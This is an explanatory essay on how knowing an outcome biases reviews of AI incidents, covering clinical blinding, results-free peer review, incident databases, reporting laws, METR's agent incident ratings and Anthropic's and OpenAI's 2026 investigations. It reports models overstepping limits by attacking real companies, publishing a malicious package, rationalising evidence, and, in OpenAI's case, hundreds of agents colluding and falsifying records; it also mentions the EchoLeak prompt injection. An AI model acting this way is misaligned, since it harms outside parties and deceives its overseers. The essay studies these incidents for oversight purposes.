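Blinding can also fail unintentionally. Houston's crime laboratory mixes mock cases into its firearms examiners' normal work to check their accuracy. The examiners know this, and they sometimes recognise a mock case. They gave inconclusive answers more often when they did, according to the science magazine Undark (2026). The laboratory's results therefore depend partly on how convincing the mock cases are. Anyone running a blind review should ask reviewers whether they recognised a case or guessed its outcome.

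### The person who writes the summary

Clinical trials often use a committee to decide what happened to each patient, for example whether a collapse was a heart attack. The committee has to know the outcome because its job is to classify it. The trial's staff instead hide which treatment the patient received, so that enthusiasm for a new drug does not affect the classification.

*Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) explains that blinding the committee is not enough, because the information it receives must also be unaffected by knowledge of the treatment. The committee usually works from a description of the event. If the person who wrote the description knew the treatment, that knowledge may have led them to emphasise some details and play down others, which would bias the committee's decision even though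 its members didn't know the treatment.

Kahan and colleagues argue this from principle and do not measure the size of the effect. It is plausible, however, because medical supervisors in experiments listed more faults in the same work when the patient had done badly. Someone who writes a case summary after learning the outcome might select facts in a similar way. The same risk applies to the case packet in an AI incident, which an editor who knows the outcome must usually prepare.

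One solution is to give reviewers the original material, such as photographs or video, so that nobody has to describe it. When that was impossible, Kahan and colleagues changed what the assessors had to decide. Their first example is a trial of two blood-transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. Each hospital followed a single policy, so all its staff knew which treatment patients received. The trial measured whether patients bled again, which doctors often judge from symptoms and blood tests. The researchers narrowed the definition to bleeding that a doctor had confirmed by looking inside the patient or by imaging. This left little room for opinion, but it missed a very small number of patients who were too ill for the procedure.

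Their second example is a trial of treatments for fluid around the lungs, which measured whether patients needed another drainage procedure. Many doctors would have refused to let a stranger make that decision, so the researchers let the patient's own doctor decide alone if an X-ray showed that fluid filled at least a third of the space around the lung. In less obvious cases, the doctor had to agree with a colleague who did not know which treatment the patient had received, and the chief investigator, who was also blinded, settled disagreements. This took more work, but it kept the treating doctor involved and used blind judgment where bias could do the most damage.

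### Journals that review a study without its results

Peer review at scholarly journals has a similar problem. Reviewers are supposed to judge whether a study asked a good question and used sound methods, but they usually read its results at the same time.

*Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (Emerson et al., 2010) describes a randomised test at two orthopaedic journals. Reviewers received one of two versions of an invented paper, which had identical methods and differed in whether the treatment made a difference. Of those who received the positive version, 97 per cent recommended publication, compared with 80 per cent of those who received the other. They also rated the methods higher, at 8.2 out of 10 against 7.5, and found about half as many of the errors that the researchers had planted. The positive result seems to have made reviewers less watchful, much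 as a patient's recovery makes doctors more lenient towards poor care.

A Registered Report removes the results by moving the review to an earlier date. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and hundreds of journals now offer it. It works as follows:

1. The authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and plan of analysis before they collect any data.
2. Reviewers assess the plan and can ask for changes, which the authors are still able to make.
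3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds.
4. The authors carry out the study and submit the complete paper.
5. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data. They may not reject the paper because the results are disappointing.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, which researchers may do because they doubt the original result, but the figure was only 50 per cent even among those that tested something new.

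Blind review does not explain all of this difference. The promise of publication also removes authors' reasons to leave a failed study unpublished or search the data for a positive result, and authors may choose the format for hypotheses they are unsure about. The comparison still suggests that ordinary journals make research look far more successful than it is.

Reviewing papers before their results are known does not appear to lower their quality. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model*, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to evaluate papers from 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. The Registered Reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. The advantage was largest for the rigour of the methods and analysis, at about one point on a scale from −4 to 4. For novelty and creativity,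 it was too small to distinguish from zero. Authors chose the format themselves, and more careful researchers may have been more likely to use it.

The format has drawbacks. Authors must wait for reviewers before starting work, and a plan fixed in advance suits testing a hypothesis better than open-ended exploration. The format also does not work for a study that is already complete, which makes it a poor model for reviewing an incident.

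Results-free review is closer to that situation. The authors have finished the study but submit it without the findings, and the journal makes a provisional decision before reviewers see them. *BMC Psychology* began a trial of this approach in 2016. It has the same problem as case summaries, because authors who know their results can write an introduction that leads up to them or describe only the analyses that worked. Registered Reports avoid this risk because their authors have no results to hint at.

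The political science journal *Comparative Political Studies* tried results-free review for a special issue, which received 19 submissions and published three, Findley and colleagues (2016) report in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?*. Reviewers paid much more attention to theory and research design than usual. They also struggled with how to interpret a finding of no effect, which could mean that the theory was wrong or that the study was too weak to test it. They had to settle that question in advance by asking whether the design could produce an informative answer either way.

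The journal received no submissions based on qualitative or interpretive research, in which scholars often develop their argument while studying the material. Removing the results from such a paper leaves little that a reviewer could assess. An incident report written as a story would present the same difficulty, because its author has usually chosen and arranged the early events to explain the ending.

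## How incident databases and reporting laws treat outcomes

Most public records of AI incidents come from news articles written after the outcome was known. Databases collect and classify these records, and a few laws now require companies to report serious cases to a government. In both systems, whether a case gets recorded depends largely on its outcome.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that held more than 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's current rules and defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. If a danger has not yet led to such an event, editors file it separately as an "issue".

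A near harm counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Editors should record an incident if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. By this rule, a destructive command sent to a server that is down belongs in the database, but the same command probably doesn't if the agent's own permission check refused it. The rule makes sense for an archive of system failures, because a system whose safeguard worked did not fail as a whole. But anyone using the archive to study how agents behave would not see the blocked commands.

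Whether an AI system's mistake counts as an incident also depends on what people do with it. An invented legal citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it with a court, but normally not if somebody catches it in a private draft. Editors also normally exclude errors that are confined to testing. This exclusion may help explain why only 2 per cent of the reported incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's records, occurred before a system's release.

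The OECD classes near misses as hazards, not incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models classify each event from a summary, then classify the articles about it. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard, even if its summary pointed to an incident. The label therefore depends partly on which facts journalists included.

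The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, accepts events that could have caused harm but did not. But the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote also requires the event to become public and to be a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The dead server would meet neither requirement, since nothing stopped working and nobody outside the company heard about it.

### Titles, severity scores and causes

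Incident titles in the AI Incident Database usually reveal the outcome. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to name the harm or failure in concrete terms. One record on the database's *AI evaluation organizations* page is titled "Claude Opus 4.7 Reportedly Compromised Real Company's Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation". Such titles help people search the archive, but readers learn of the reported break-in before they learn what the model had been told.

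Atherton and McGregor warn editors against hindsight bias, which they describe as treating a later recall or verdict "as though the risk was obvious at the incident date". Editors should preserve the order of events and distinguish what people knew at each stage. Judging by the experiments, a warning alone probably does little, but a clear chronology would at least let a later reader stop before the outcome. Press reports often don't contain enough information to write such a chronology.

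Some records also have classifications by analysts from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists their questions, which cover deaths, injuries, the level of harm and whether the technology can be clearly linked to the adverse outcome. Two analysts classify each incident independently, but both know what happened. They must decide whether tangible harm occurred without considering whether an AI was involved, but no rule requires them to assess the technology without considering the harm.

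CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur, so that researchers can study both. Severity scores often cover only harm that occurred. The MIT AI Risk Repository scores impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), so the dead server incident would score at or near the bottom however much risk the agent took. In the OECD's monitor, a language model generates the severity score from three news articles when the monitor adds the event, so the score reflects what the press knew in the first few days.

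The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* also sets out a standard form for reporting incidents, meant as a benchmark for different countries and industries. The OECD started with 88 possible criteria and kept 29. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to the incident. Anyone completing the form must therefore assess the system's role and the damage together.

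Classifying incidents by harm can also group cases with different causes. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries. Unexpected braking triggered one, and a misidentified stop sign triggered the other. A classification without that context could treat them as the same kind of accident, although they would need different repairs.

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page describes a separate scheme for causes, named for goals, methods and failures. Annotators work back from the observed harm to the technical faults that probably produced it, mark each fault as "known" or "potential", and attach supporting text from the report. The most common known fault is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. These rules discourage unsupported guesses, but annotators still look for faults in cases they know ended badly. In a similar task, physicians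 who reviewed colleagues' reasoning found about twice as many errors when the ending implied a wrong diagnosis.

Another scheme in the database records intent, defined by whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Annotators have labelled 560 incidents unintentional and 416 intentional, according to the AI Incident Database. Intent is usually obvious in a scam that uses a fake video, but much less so when an agent exceeds its instructions. Someone who knows the result may then overestimate how much anyone expected it.

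The reporting template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues comes closest to separating conduct from outcome. Reporters first describe what the system did and are instructed not to explain why. They then give details of the system, the impact and the suspected causes, in that order. A regulator could pass the first part to an assessor and hold back the rest. The description might still be slanted, because the writer knew the outcome.

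### Laws that require a report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring and medicine. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not include near misses. The deadline also depends on the type of harm. Companies have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else.

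The European Commission has published templates for these reports, which include the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" The definitive cause goes in a final report. The first question could lead a company to look for a fault in the system when the main failure was in how somebody used it.

Article 73 has little practical effect so far. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, their reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues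 noted in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

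1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

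The clause on deception is the only one that doesn't require harm, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, now uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

The following table applies these rules to variations on the agent's command to erase a server, assuming that each law covers the system.

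| What followed the command | AI Incident Database | OECD definitions | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer lost records | Incident | Incident | Reportable if the harm was serious | Not reportable |
| The server was switched off | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| The agent's own permission check refused the command | Usually not an incident | Probably a hazard | Not reportable | Not reportable |
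| The server was switched off, and the agent hid the command from its developer's monitoring | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard | Not reportable | Reportable if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Even the clause on deception leaves room for outcome bias. A company has to decide whether a model's conduct showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, usually knowing that no catastrophe followed. In experiments, doctors judged poor care more leniently when the patient recovered. A company could be similarly lenient, and it also has an interest in concluding that it has nothing to report.

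### Why the laws rely on harm

A regulator with limited staff has to deal with the worst cases first, and it needs a test it can enforce. An inspector can usually establish that somebody died or that a power station shut down, but proving that a model took an unacceptable risk may require logs that only the developer holds. Sidhu and colleagues note that wider reporting duties could burden companies and the authorities that read the reports. But they also cite researchers who want companies to report every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total.

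How a reporting system treats outcomes depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. Some exist to help an industry learn, and others to hold companies accountable. Few do both, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer a report. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

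Aviation combines voluntary reporting with regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. A similar channel for AI could collect near misses while the law continued to require reports of serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although such systems are standard in mature high-risk industries.

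Wei and Heim distinguish four stages at which incidents could be reported. A hazard is a dangerous condition in an AI system, and it becomes a "situation" when the system meets an environment where the condition matters. A near miss or a harm event may follow. In the invented case, the hazard is an agent that treats any password it finds as permission. The situation begins when the agent reaches a machine with a password on it. A company that reported at either stage would do so before anyone knew whether the second server was live.

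### Rating what the agent did

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has built a collection of incidents based mainly on conduct. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, first compiled for a report on February to March 2026, contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR rates each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions).

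Each rating has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers an agent that stayed within its task, and the highest covers one that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Twenty-five of the 44 cases involved both overreach and deception. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent managed to disable its monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

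The ratings do not include the damage an agent caused, but the agent's success may still affect them. Within each tier, METR had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 score overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to get the same result. An agent that broke into a live server could therefore score higher than one that tried the same method on a dead server, because it achieved more. METR does not describe hiding the result from the model.

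The way METR chose the cases also limits what readers can conclude from them. Eighteen came from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It kept those that seemed most interesting in a quick, informal review. Another 24 came from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference probably reflects what each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

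METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that investigators would also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. That question applies equally to harmless incidents, but if companies judge seriousness by the damage done, investigators won't ask it about the dead server.

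### The records an investigator needs

None of these databases, laws or frameworks provides for hiding the outcome from an assessor. Press-based records could hardly support such a review, because journalists know the outcome when they choose which early facts to report, and assessors could easily recognise well-known cases. The database also cannot supply a fair set of harmless cases for comparison, because the press does not cover agents' uneventful work. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat its counts as rates of harm.

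Even a detailed public account of an incident can omit why the AI system acted as it did. In 2025, researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the assistant had mistaken the instructions for the user's own, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. A reviewer would need to know this to judge the assistant's conduct.

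The activity logs that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep could help answer such questions. Investigators would also need the exact model version and settings to reconstruct the case. Developers should record each tool's condition before, during and after the agent used it. In the invented case, that record would show whether the server was live, so anyone preparing a blind case packet would have to remove part of it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend timestamping system changes and signs of harm, which would make it easier to cut the record at the right point.

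Companies don't keep complete logs indefinitely, because storage costs money and users have a right to privacy. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. They suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an incident needs further investigation.

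Under that arrangement, the outcome can determine which logs survive. A customer who loses records will complain, and the company will save the log, but a command that timed out may attract no attention until the log is gone. Automated monitoring would catch some of these cases, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents, and people are less likely to notice an event that did them no harm. Ezell and colleagues also propose keeping logs longer whenever an agent does risky work, such as handling money or using someone's accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem. This would preserve evidence of near misses that come to light late.

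## How AI companies and outside investigators reviewed recent incidents

AI companies hold the detailed logs that public databases lack. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used theirs to investigate serious incidents involving their own models, and outside researchers examined part of OpenAI's evidence. None of the published investigations described here reports using a reviewer who did not know how the case had ended. Anthropic did withhold the ending in some experiments, but only from copies of a model.

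### Two verdicts on the same incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic began searching its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model was attempting a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, and it attacked real organisations.

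Anthropic searched for signs that a model had reached the internet rather than signs of damage. This was sensible because the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed nothing, so waiting for complaints would have missed those incidents. But in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

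A search for internet access can't find the equivalent of the command sent to a dead server, which here is a run where a model reasoned just as badly inside a properly sealed test.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). Anthropic thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the simulation. It also credited its newest model, an internal research model, for stopping when it realised its target was real.

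Anthropic withdrew much of this in its second report, on 9 September. It still named a configuration error as the immediate cause, but it also found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

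### Hindsight or better evidence

Anthropic knew about most of the damage in July, so new knowledge of it can't explain much of the change. The first report described the 15 systems and the stolen credentials, and it attributed the most serious impact to a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. If the September reviewers had judged by harm alone, they should have been hardest on Opus 4.7. They were harder on Mythos 5 because of how it had reasoned. They were also less worried about the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took control of an outside system and read someone's personal information, largely because that model had repeatedly tried to abandon the task.

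The methods had changed more than the known outcomes. In July, Anthropic had relied heavily on chains of thought in which the models often called the internet a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed, and that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited the analysis. The first report came just a week after the search began. By September, researchers had rerun the models under altered conditions, questioned them at different points and examined their internal activity.

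Still, some of the evidence against Mythos 5 was already in the July report, which recorded that the model recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", talked itself out of the worry and never reconsidered. Anthropic explained these facts as part of an operational failure in July and as biased reasoning in September. By then, the UK AI Security Institute had reported a separate incident involving Mythos 5 on 4 August, which Anthropic was also investigating, and METR was about to review the work. Either could have made the reviewers stricter. We can't tell how much, because nobody judged the transcripts without knowing about these developments.

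The outcome may have influenced the September assessment. Anthropic searched its training records for similar reasoning and found only milder examples, but it defined severity "in terms of the outcomes of the biased reasoning". Many training tasks are simulations in which a model cannot harm anyone, so under this definition, reasoning that would be dangerous elsewhere can be rated as mild.

Outcomes can also influence which transcripts reviewers choose to study. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs of one test, and Anthropic studied the run with the most aggressive actions most closely. Because the four runs shared a task and a target, they are about as close as real incidents come to the hypothetical pair of agents. Reviewers could have rated all four transcripts up to the first attack, without learning which run went on to delete a user's account.

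Anthropic corrected two details the day after publication. It had written that the malicious package stayed online for about 90 minutes, but it was online for under an hour. It had also written that the research model entered several neighbouring systems, but the model entered one. Both errors made the outcome look worse. Two errors are too few to show a bias, but the July report had given more accurate figures for both.

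### Rerunning a model from the decision point

Investigators can rerun a language model to see what else it might have done, which they cannot do with a person. A model's output is partly random, so the same record can lead to different actions. In resampling, researchers give the model a transcript up to a chosen point and let it continue, many times. The share of reruns that end in a given action estimates how likely that action was.

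Anthropic restarted the research model that had stopped its attack from the point where the model had recognised a real company's name, and let it take up to ten further actions. The model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the reruns. The researchers then altered the record, or wrote the beginning of the model's next reasoning themselves, to see what affected whether it backed off.

| What the researchers changed | Reruns in which the model backed off |
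|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Made the company look fictitious | 0% |
| Began its thoughts with a statement that the internet was simulated | 0% |
| Began its thoughts with neutral text | 14% |
| Began its thoughts with a statement that the company was real | 100% |

The good ending that Anthropic had praised in July was therefore partly luck. The model responded to evidence that the company was real, since it never backed off when the company looked fictitious. But it seldom drew the right conclusion, and the published run was one of the exceptions. A reviewer who knew only that the model had stopped would have overrated the model, much as doctors overrate poor care when the patient recovers.

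How much luck was involved depends on what the model would have done later. Anthropic points out that a model with a small chance of stopping at each stage may still be likely to stop eventually. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions and about a 90 per cent chance within 400. If it tends to make the same choice each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Even in the first case, the model would have plenty of time to do damage, and the 5.5 per cent figure comes from a moment when the evidence for stopping was unusually clear.

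The bad outcome in the Mythos 5 case looks much less like bad luck. Anthropic ran a simulated version of the exercise 150 times, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system, in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Nobody was harmed, so the severity ratings were based on the models' actions. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the AI system directing the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Unlike in a real incident, a model that concluded it was in a simulation was also correct.

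Resampling can also show what other models would have done in the same position. This is like sending a disputed scan to 31 radiologists who know nothing about the lawsuit. Anthropic gave nine models transcripts that stopped just before a harmful action and recorded whether each model would take that action on the next turn. The figures below are approximate.

| Model that continued the transcript | Held back in the Mythos 5 case | Held back in the research model case | Held back in the Opus 4.7 case |
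|---|---|---|---|
| The model originally involved | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Mythos 5 was the least likely of the nine models to hold back in its own case, which supports the harsh verdict on it. The research model's decision to attack its neighbours was more ordinary, since Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 almost always did the same. A common mistake can still be serious, though, and the danger was apparently recognisable, because two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, held back there about 85 per cent of the time.

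These comparisons have limits. A rerun keeps everything already in the transcript, including any harmful steps the model has taken, and those steps seem to make it more likely to continue. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent if three more turns followed. In longer reruns, another Claude model had to simulate the computers' replies. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify the results, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

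Hindsight can also bias the choice of starting points. Anthropic restarted the models just before actions it already knew were harmful. A model might have had a better opportunity to stop 50 steps earlier, before anything had gone wrong, and investigators working backwards from the harm could miss it.

### Reading the evidence without the story

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was on the real internet. It showed each output the model had received from other computers during the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, and asked whether the output was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The copies classified 79 per cent of the outputs as likely signs of a real system. In the original chain of thought, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent that way, had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation, and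 had not addressed the question for the other 27 per cent.

This result offers some protection against hindsight bias. The clues may seem obvious to a person only because they know about the break-in, but the copies were not told about it. The copies were also the same model as the original, so lack of ability can't explain why the original interpreted the evidence so differently.

The gap between 79 and 1 per cent nevertheless exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original was working on something else and could ignore the question. Excluding the outputs on which the original took no position barely changes the gap, since it called nearly all the rest simulated. More importantly, the copies had not read the instructions, which said there was no internet access. This gave the original a good reason to expect a simulation, and cybersecurity exercises often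 include realistic details.

Bayes' rule shows how far those instructions could excuse the model. Suppose they justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each suspicious output was twice as likely to come from a real system. After one such output, the odds would be 99 to 2, and the model could still reasonably believe it was in a simulation. After ten independent outputs, the odds would be 99 to 1,024, making a real system about ten times as likely as a simulation. The actual outputs were not fully independent, because a very good simulation would look realistic every time. Even so, the instructions are a much better excuse for discounting one clue than for discounting hundreds.

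Questioning the model partway through the transcript gives a better idea of what it could have known at the decision point. Anthropic paused the transcript at many places and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that they might. By action 250, it did so in only about 15 per cent, although it had continued to receive evidence that the systems were real. The instructions had not changed, so they do not easily explain the drop.

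Some of the other interviews are weaker evidence. Researchers told the internal research model that it had explained away signs of a real system and asked whether that was biased. It at least partly agreed every time, but the question strongly suggested that answer. Anthropic found that the wording of a question affected the models' replies, as it can with human witnesses.

### A bad action does not show a bad intention

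Model forensics is the study of why a model acted as it did. Its premise is that a harmful action alone does not show a harmful intention. The model may have misunderstood its instructions, held a false belief about its surroundings, thought it had permission, or picked up a habit of finishing tasks by any means. Each explanation requires a different fix. Investigators can test the explanations by working out what each one predicts, changing the relevant part of the record and rerunning the model.

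In the Opus 4.7 case, for example, the model attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. One possible explanation was that it mistook the company for a simulation. If so, better evidence that the company was real should have stopped it. Anthropic inserted a registration record showing that the business was years old, but the model still engaged with the company's system in 67 per cent of reruns, compared with 69 per cent before. Another possible explanation was that the model thought it had permission. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining engagement was reading rather than attacking. A direct message from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

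These results suggest that Opus 4.7 wrongly assumed it had permission and would have respected a clear refusal. It may still have been reckless, because it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. The research model also looks less like a determined attacker given its options. Its original target had shut down automatically, which left the model with an impossible task. When researchers restarted it from the point where it discovered this and gave it a command for ending the test without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time. The lack of an exit was a fault in the test that a reviewer who looked only at the attack might have missed.

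The same method produced evidence against Mythos 5. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time whichever evidence it saw, which an honest mistake about its surroundings would not explain. Only an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

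Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. It found possible signs of rationalising in 4 per cent of 2,430 answers from Mythos 5, but treats this as weak evidence. The model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the phrase "building a justification for continuing" in a tool's output may simply have described that text. Researchers looking for self-deception could easily read too much into it. Anthropic had a useful check for the research model. It looked for the same signs in answers where that model had decided to stop, and did not reliably find them.

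Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something and how much weight to give its account of itself. The company published the Mythos 5 transcript so that outsiders could form their own view. It also signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gave METR access to other transcripts and to staff who could share confidential information.

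### The outside investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident was far larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August.

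OpenAI chose the transcripts. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", including mentions of the message board, the vulnerabilities used in the attack and Hugging Face's web addresses. This is a reasonable way to start reconstructing a break-in, but it can miss activity that nobody yet knows to look for.

The investigators discovered how incomplete the set was by trying to trace random messages from the board to their authors. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which included any agent whose record mentioned the message board during the main period. The investigators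 could then trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and nearly all the rest to a likely author.

With the fuller set, Wijk and colleagues could follow messages between agents and piece together the large joint projects from which the attack had grown. They also learned that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have published an account based on a minority of the agents' activity. Even the final set covered only agents that had used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators did not examine those that never found the board or compare their reasoning with that of the agents that used it.

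The outcome helped set the limits of the investigation. OpenAI ended the period under review on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. The investigation did not cover agents' later compromise of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* welcomed the access but complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow.

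METR had said that a full investigation would require access to complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved, according to The Decoder. At OpenAI, the investigators received nearly complete transcripts for the relevant period and spoke to nine researchers. But they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they couldn't resample it to see how often the same situation led to an attack. The number of agents partly makes up for this. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, so participation was clearly not a fluke. However, the agents read the same messages and encouraged one another, so they can't be treated as independent trials.

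The investigators knew the outcome throughout, but they read random samples as well as the most striking examples. They also looked for evidence in the agents' favor by searching for any that had tried to warn a human. They found between three and six agents that had briefly considered it and none that had done it.

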